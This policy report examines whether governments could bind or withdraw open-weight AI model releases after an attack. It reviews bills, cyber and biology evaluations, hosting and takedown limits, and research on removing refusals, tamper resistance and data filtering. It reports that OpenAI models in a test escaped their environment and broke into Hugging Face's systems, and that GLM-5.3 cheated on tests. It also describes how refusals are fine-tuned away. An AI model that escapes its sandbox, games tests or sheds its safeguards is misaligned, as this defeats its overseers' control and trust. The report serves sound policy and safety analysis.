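# Feasibility of binding limits on open-weight model releases after an AI-enabled attack

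## What would a binding limit on open-weight releases be?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies that publish weights include Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A release limit is a legal rule that bars, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights.

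Limits on open-weight releases became a political issue in 2026. In July, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models led many technology companies to sign a letter defending open weights. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The harder question is what a government could do after an attack carried out with AI, when many capable open-weight models are already on computers that no developer can reach.

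### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to oversee the most capable models, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output.

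People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. But anyone who has the weights, which are the expensive product of training, can use the model without rebuilding it.

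A user downloads the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, the main public repository, and runs the model on a personal or rented machine without any connection to the developer. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a rare language or a company's filing system, and it can also remove the model's refusals to help with harmful requests.

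The largest models still demand a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. That is less of a barrier than it sounds, because one capable team can do the work for everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describe how such a team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. (Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm: trained refusals, filters, monitoring.)

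Distillation can transfer abilities from closed models to open ones. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, copying many of its abilities with much less computing power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of American frontier models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at a given date.

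Open-weight models have ordinary uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that the law firm uses them where data cannot leave its own systems, and notes that security testers need them for authorised work that commercial services regularly refuse. A release limit would affect these users too.

The difference between the two kinds of model is clearest after something has gone wrong. If a developer learns that someone used its closed model to plan an attack, it can search its records, then find and suspend the account. It can then patch the model, by training it to refuse such requests or by adding a filter, and every user gets the change at once because they all rely on the developer's copy. If the patch fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

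With an open-weight model, each of those steps breaks down:

- The developer has no record of the misuse, since the model ran on the attacker's hardware, and has no account to suspend.
- It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has every reason not to.
- It can take down the download page. Newcomers then have to look elsewhere, while every existing copy goes on working.

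The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that once weights are available for download, there is no way to roll back all the copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates.

The ability to act on misuse of a closed model is a real advantage, but it falls short of full control because the developer has to notice the misuse first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal security tests had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

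### Binding and voluntary limits

In this report, a limit is binding if a developer cannot lawfully publish weights without meeting the rule's conditions, and if some authority can stop or punish a developer that tries.

Company policy fails that test. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses certain danger thresholds, but a developer can adopt, ignore or rewrite such a framework as it likes. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, citing safety concerns, while Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Both companies were free to do the opposite. If one company holds back a model as too dangerous, another can publish a similar one the next day.

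Voluntary government testing is harder to classify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress sees this as a practice of government approval for frontier releases. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review programme "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to take part risks export controls or some other intervention. But by his account, the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. So as of August, the informal pressure that came close to licensing for OpenAI did not extend to them.

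A mandatory evaluation can still leave developers free to release a model that fails it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require every frontier developer to submit to evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. The evaluators could not block the release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without them. MacCarthy concludes that safety reviews need a ban on the models that fail them.

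### The forms a limit can take

Limits differ in whom they bind and when they take effect. Timing matters more for open weights than for most products because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

| Form of limit | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Developers of models above a set capability or size | At publication, with no permission on offer |
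| Licensing | Developers, who need a government's permission | Before publication |
| Mandatory testing | Developers, and the testers who judge the model | Before publication; it stops a release only if a failed test does |
| Delayed or staged release | Developers | Between first limited access and publication of the weights |
| Export control | Anyone who sends weights, or the chips for training, abroad | At the transfer |
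| Duties on hosting sites | Repositories and cloud companies | After publication, for as long as they host the model |
| Ban on use or possession | Companies and individuals who hold a copy | After download |

The American proposals of late 2026 cover several of the limits in the table. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply at an earlier stage than any limit in the table. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need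 a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all, and that the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

Staged release already exists as a voluntary practice. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. A legal version would make this sequence mandatory. It would allow time for testing and for defenders to prepare, but the weights would still become public unless the tests went badly.

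Export controls are poorly suited to model weights. Anyone in the world can download a file from a public repository, so a rule against sending weights to particular countries comes close to a rule against publishing them. Chips are easier to control because, as Mishcon de Reya observes, they are scarce and physical, while software can be copied at almost no cost.

Only the last two rows of the table apply to models that have already been released. MacCarthy focuses mainly on hosting. He argues that anyone who wants a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. This claim is too strong for copies that people have already saved to their own machines, but it may well hold for casual users. Amodei objects to the reported ban on business use because attackers are unlikely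 to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would not apply to them. A wider ban on possession would at least cover them formally. MacCarthy compares it to gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals stay armed.

Emergency shutdown orders would do very little about open-weight models. A bipartisan bill of July 2026, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That works when the company runs the model, but the company can't shut down copies that thousands of strangers are running.

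### Marginal risk

Whether a limit prevents harm depends on a model's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models and found the research of the time insufficient to measure it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

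In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked (recounted in Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). All four are closed models. Suppose a new open-weight model can write a bombing plan of the same quality and nothing worse. If the government blocks its release, a would-be bomber can get much the same plan from one of the four chatbots. The model is dangerous in absolute terms, but its marginal risk is close to zero, so the limit achieves almost nothing. Suppose instead that the new model can guide an amateur through a pathogen-making step that no textbook, website or existing model explains. Blocking that release denies an attacker help that is not available anywhere else.

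The comparison changes over time. If the four companies patched their chatbots, the marginal risk of the imagined bombing-plan model would rise, even though the model itself had not changed. Each open release also becomes part of what is "already available" when the next one is judged, which can lower that next release's marginal risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound across releases even when each looks acceptable alone. A regulator that assessed only the latest model could therefore approve a series of releases that together add a large risk.

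Lawmakers have begun to write a version of the idea into statute. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer could rely on this exclusion by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same answer.

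### The attack in question

The scenario is an attack that causes mass casualties or severe damage, with material help from an AI model, meaning help that made the attack more likely to succeed or more harmful. The FRONTIER Act gives a rough sense of scale, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a mass-casualty attack of that size with demonstrated material help from a model, but there are records of smaller cases and plots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots that had support from AI chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), which tracks extremists' use of technology, has documented more than 30 public cases involving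 AI.

The closest thing to an exception is firsthand testimony from Nigeria. Former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, one of the world's deadliest armed groups, told Juelich that the group had used AI for years. One said that AI had advised them on chemicals that made their bombs more powerful. Some of the attacks may have killed many people. But as HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, so it cannot show how much a model contributed to any particular attack.

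### Three tests of feasibility

Whether a limit is feasible after such an attack depends on legal power, enforceability and the consent of the states where the developers are based.

Legal power means that a government has the authority to stop a publication, or could get it in time to matter. Even the strongest American proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is weak on timing. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but that most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

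To enforce a limit, authorities would have to notice a forbidden release, stop it before copies spread, and keep it off the sites and servers that most people use. A limit can be worth having even if enforcement falls well short of perfect, as long as it keeps a dangerous model away from enough of the people who would misuse it.

Agreement between governments matters because developers are subject to different governments. Amodei, who wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, concedes that it would work only if it were global and the Chinese Communist Party agreed to it. MacCarthy thinks Washington could gain leverage by making access to the American market depend on safety review. Without an international agreement, the United States could strictly enforce a sound licensing law against Meta, and Moonshot could still publish an equally capable model from Beijing.

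## What can the models already in circulation do, and can they be withdrawn?

A limit passed after an attack would come too late for every model already published. By early December 2026 those models included Kimi K3 from Moonshot, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, all Chinese and free to download. Testers have studied their hacking abilities closely, but much less is known about what they could contribute to a biological attack, which could kill far more people.

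### Hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 without its weights, which it planned to publish by 27 July. In the meantime, two government testing bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the model. Their results, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, came out on 23 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a licence that lets others use, modify and redistribute the model.

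The institutes tested how well Kimi K3 writes exploits, which are code that turns a flaw in a program into control over it. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a recent flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

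The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing the company's data, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | Average progress through The Last Ones |
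|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 24% | 0 of 41 | Step 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 32% | 0 of 41 | Step 17 of 32 |
| Leading US closed models | 76% | 20 of 41 on average | Step 28.5 of 32 |

The percentages and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Small differences between these figures deserve little weight, since CAISI's own report earlier in July put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is too large to be explained by this kind of variation.

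Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold in the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt had no consequences. On a well-monitored network, the first failure might alert the victim. A small company with an unmonitored network is more like the simulation, so the nine failures are less reassuring there.

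Both tests leave out parts of a real attack. The Last Ones was built with a way through, which a real network may not have. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can find new ones. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks during the tests. A would-be attacker may therefore get more practical help from Kimi K3 than from a closed model that is far better at hacking but refuses, and marginal risk depends on this difference.

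AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an earlier, broader set of tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The tests included 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form). Eighteen suit a technically minded novice, and eight normally call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier, but did worse on The Last Ones, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

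Safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got past this by retrying a few times. AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through a network lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

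These results were out of date by the end of the summer. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) counts 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. In July, Kimi K3 had failed to build a complete exploit for any flaw.

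Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and wants mandatory testing of models like this one. But other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly:

- CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).
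- The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for any openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

Irregular also found GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. Correct answers on a hacking benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of skill if no one has checked how the model reached them.

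A regulator considering a withdrawal order can't treat a published model's score on release day as the limit of what people will eventually get out of it. Z.AI says, in a passage quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. The GLM-5.2 weights available in June scored 24% on ExploitBench. By August, that further training had produced one of the most capable hacking models that anyone could download. Few others have the data, staff and chips that Z.AI had to do this.

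The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would have included few examples of hacking. This is the outlet's inference, and nobody has confirmed it. If it is right, Kimi K3's weakness at hacking comes more from missing training examples than from limited ability, and someone with better examples could correct it with further training.

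Closed models have also improved. In December, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had hardened and in which it had planted no route for attackers. This is a much harder test than The Last Ones. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from about half a year earlier.

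Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose newsletter Blanco cites, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert takes this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. This is some evidence, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Biology

Most of the public evidence on biology is about whether open models will answer dangerous questions, and much less is about whether the answers would help anyone.

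GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded the answers only on compliance and detail, not correctness, so a long, confident but useless answer would have scored as dangerous.

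The nonprofit SaferAI judged the same model more harshly. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the "dual-use" biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. This is compatible with CAISI's results, since a question that a vaccine researcher might ask is much less likely to trigger a refusal than an openly malicious one. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 similarly refused most requests with a stated criminal purpose but wrote exploits without any refusals when the task looked like ordinary technical work.

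Open models now nearly match closed ones in general scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open model GLM-5.2 and between 90.9% and 95.5% for three leading American models. However, exams don't test the practical skills needed to work with a pathogen in a laboratory, and those skills may be the hard part of a biological attack.

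In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted the models of the time into green, yellow and red risk zones. No model reached red, the level at which the lab thinks developers should suspend work. In biology and chemistry, however, the lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in yellow, where it calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. It added that firmer claims would need more detailed study. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the finding that none reached red does not carry over to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

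To measure how much danger an open model adds, researchers would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only textbooks and the internet, and see which group gets further on a safe stand-in for the real task. None of these evaluations did that. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests. After a biological attack, a government deciding whether to withdraw a model would therefore have little idea how much risk the model had been adding, or how much of it withdrawal would remove.

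### What a withdrawal order would reach

If a government ordered the withdrawal of GLM-5.3, the order would go first to Z.AI, which is based in Beijing and could ignore a foreign command. If Z.AI complied, it could delete its download pages and stop offering the model through its own service within a day. Axios reports that the company concedes it has no control beyond that.

Z.AI has also given up its legal claim on the copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the work. A developer that changed its mind would have trouble demanding that people take down copies it had expressly allowed. Moonshot kept a little more leverage over Kimi K3, because large businesses that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

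Hosting sites are the most promising place to enforce a withdrawal. Hugging Face holds about 3 million models and serves more than 18 million developers (Antipov, *Nvidia покупает Hugging Face за $12,93 млрд*, 2026). In September Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced that it would buy the site for $12.9 billion (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models*, 2026). Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, so it would have strong reasons to obey an order to remove a model. But it profits when people run open models on its chips, so it also has a reason to oppose broad orders before the government issues them.

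Hugging Face could remove the official copy of GLM-5.3 almost at once, but removing everything that users have made from it would be harder. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July with tags showing that their safeguards had been removed. That number overstates the immediate danger, because it predates GLM-5.3 and the tags don't indicate how capable a model is. By November, though, the models without safeguards included versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1. The makers of one GLM-5.3 variant advertised it for offensive hacking and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware.

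Hugging Face's rules already prohibit models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker found one case in which the site removed a model under these rules, in early October. It was a version of GLM-5.3 labeled in its name as being for offensive cyberattacks. In November, the same creator still had another GLM-5.3 stripped of its safeguards on the site, without that label, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

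Part of Hugging Face's difficulty is deciding whether a model is "designed" for crime, because a model without refusals may not be. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". Security testers and novelists have uses for such a model. A legal order could ban every version of GLM-5.3, whatever its purpose, so that Hugging Face would no longer have to guess at anyone's intentions.

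To remove a banned model, a hosting site would have to find its copies and modified versions. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the files and therefore their fingerprints. Staff would then have to rely on names, tags and descriptions, and an uploader could rename the model to avoid detection. More thorough checks are possible, such as comparing a suspicious model's structure and weights with those of the original, but the site would have to run them across millions of uploads.

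Other sites could still offer the models. ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China, hosts many of the same models and has no duty to obey an American or European order. Removing models from file-sharing networks would be even harder, because those networks have no central operator. On BitTorrent, the best known, users download pieces of a file directly from one another, and the file stays available as long as someone keeps sharing a complete copy.

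In 2023 Meta tried to stop the spread of leaked model weights and failed. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including the code-sharing site GitHub, but the files kept spreading. Within days a volunteer had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

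Meta had several advantages that a government would lack today. It wanted the weights back, it had never given the public permission to copy them, and it was chasing a handful of known files in the first days of their spread. GLM-5.3 had been freely and lawfully available for over three months by early December. The only new obstacle for people sharing files is their size. The whole LLaMA family came to a little over 200 gigabytes, while Kimi K3 alone would take more than a terabyte even when heavily compressed. That slows copying, but plenty of people have drives that large.

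None of these measures can reach private copies. Governments hold some of them. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on servers it controlled. Companies, universities and hobbyists hold others, and there is no register of them. The number of copies depends heavily on the model. CAISI found that a month after its release in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. An order issued within days of an unpopular model's release might leave few private copies. But a single copy is enough for sharing to resume, and a model that had just played a part in a notorious attack would soon become more popular.

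### What an order could still achieve

An order that fails to recover the weights could still make them harder to get. Many people who misuse a model will not know how to strip its safeguards or where to find a hidden copy. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering stripped models to everyone on a public site. Taking those models off Hugging Face might stop a curious teenager who gives up after a failed search, but a criminal gang would need only one member who could find a copy or strip the safeguards.

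Lawful businesses would mostly comply with a withdrawal order, because they have auditors, insurers and something to lose, but they include few attackers. AISI notes that open models appeal to these businesses partly because no supplier can change or retire a model they rely on. Once they saw that an order could withdraw a model, they would lose that assurance even for models that had nothing to do with an attack. An order would also hurt some defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its response when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

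Cloud companies offer a better target, because the biggest models need more memory than most people own. The arithmetic is simple. Developers often store each weight in eight bits, or one byte, so a model with 750 billion weights takes up about 750 gigabytes. That is the size that Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives for GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips on which CAISI ran the model, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Six of them would just hold the weights, and in practice an operator would use a server with eight, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights by Moonshot's count. At the same precision it would fill about twenty H200s before doing any work. (GLM-5.3 should be as large as GLM-5.2, since Z.AI says that the two share a base model, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it at 320 billion weights.)

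Few attackers other than states would buy such machines, so most would rent. Some cloud companies host open models and charge by the token, and these could remove GLM-5.3 as soon as an order arrived. Others rent out bare machines and generally don't inspect what customers run on them. If an order only told these companies not to offer GLM-5.3, customers could still load their own copies. To prevent this, a government would have to make the companies check their customers or look for signs of the banned model, and would need foreign providers to do the same.

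An order to stop hosting an open-weight model could take away cheap access to it. AISI estimated that a full-length run on The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who pays those prices shares expensive machines with thousands of other customers. If every lawful provider dropped the model, the attacker would have to rent or buy an entire server, which would cost much more and take some skill to set up. That could be a serious obstacle for someone acting alone.

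Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in its eight-bit form instead of the original sixteen and found no significant loss on the benchmarks it checked. Four bits per weight would bring the model down to about 375 gigabytes. In 2025 hobbyists ran DeepSeek R1, which is almost as large, at four bits on a single Apple desktop computer that cost around $10,000. One of the stripped GLM-5.3 variants that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face was already in a four-bit format. A long network attack that takes hours on a proper server would probably take days on a desktop, but the delay matters little to an attacker who is in no hurry.

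Smaller models need even less hardware. Stokel-Walker also found a stripped model with 35 billion weights, marketed for offensive security, which at four bits would fit on one good gaming graphics card. None of the evaluations above measured how dangerous a model of that size is, and it is surely much weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3. The best indication that lighter models can do real damage comes from GLM-5.3 Flash, Z.AI's lighter version of GLM-5.3. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports that Anthropic got Flash to assemble a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. If that figure is right, an order aimed only at the largest models would miss some of the models that a lone attacker could most easily afford to run.

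## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the model?

A licensing law could let developers publish dangerous models provided they build in safeguards. This differs from a ban on those models only if some safeguard keeps working after other people change the model. If none does, the regulator can only assess how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and refuse permission if it would be too dangerous.

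Trained refusals almost never survive once anyone can change the model. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better, but the evidence for this comes from small models and mostly concerns biology.

### Why refusals come off

Developers of closed models use filters, separate programs that check requests and answers. A developer can publish its filters along with a model's weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

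Refusals are part of the weights, so removing them takes slightly more work. A model learns biology, chemistry and programming during pretraining, the long first stage in which the developer trains it to predict enormous amounts of text. In a much shorter later stage, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Further training that rewards compliance can undo the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests.

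Other models are just as easy to change. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost most of its knowledge is little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In a smaller trial, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same type of attack, so the larger model's size gave it no protection.

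These scores show that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were correct or would help anyone do harm.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that trains a model on its own customer records could weaken the safeguards without knowing it, and a licence condition forbidding deliberate removal would not prevent this.

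### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 several research groups tried to make safeguards that would withstand fine-tuning. One well-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published that August. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for harm, checks what the attack achieves, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

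Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples. The defences fail sooner in these tests partly because developers train each one against a narrow range of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

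Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had hardened and released. The hardening lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before anyone attacked it, the hardened model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, and few users would want it.

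The same team applied seven defences to three models and found none that resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Careless fine-tuning by a business looks more like the weak attack than the strong one. These methods may therefore be worth requiring as protection against accidents, though they would do little to stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

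### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training is meant to hide knowledge that the model already has. Data filtering removes dangerous text before pretraining, so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for training data. A program first searched each document for terms common in research on biological threats. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a small AI classifier, which labeled them as either about biological threats or about ordinary biology. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document caught by the first stage, about 8% of the total. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

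The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. It tested them on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder form of the test, which gives no list of answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

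The team tested whether the effect of filtering would last by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted learning the material through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining.

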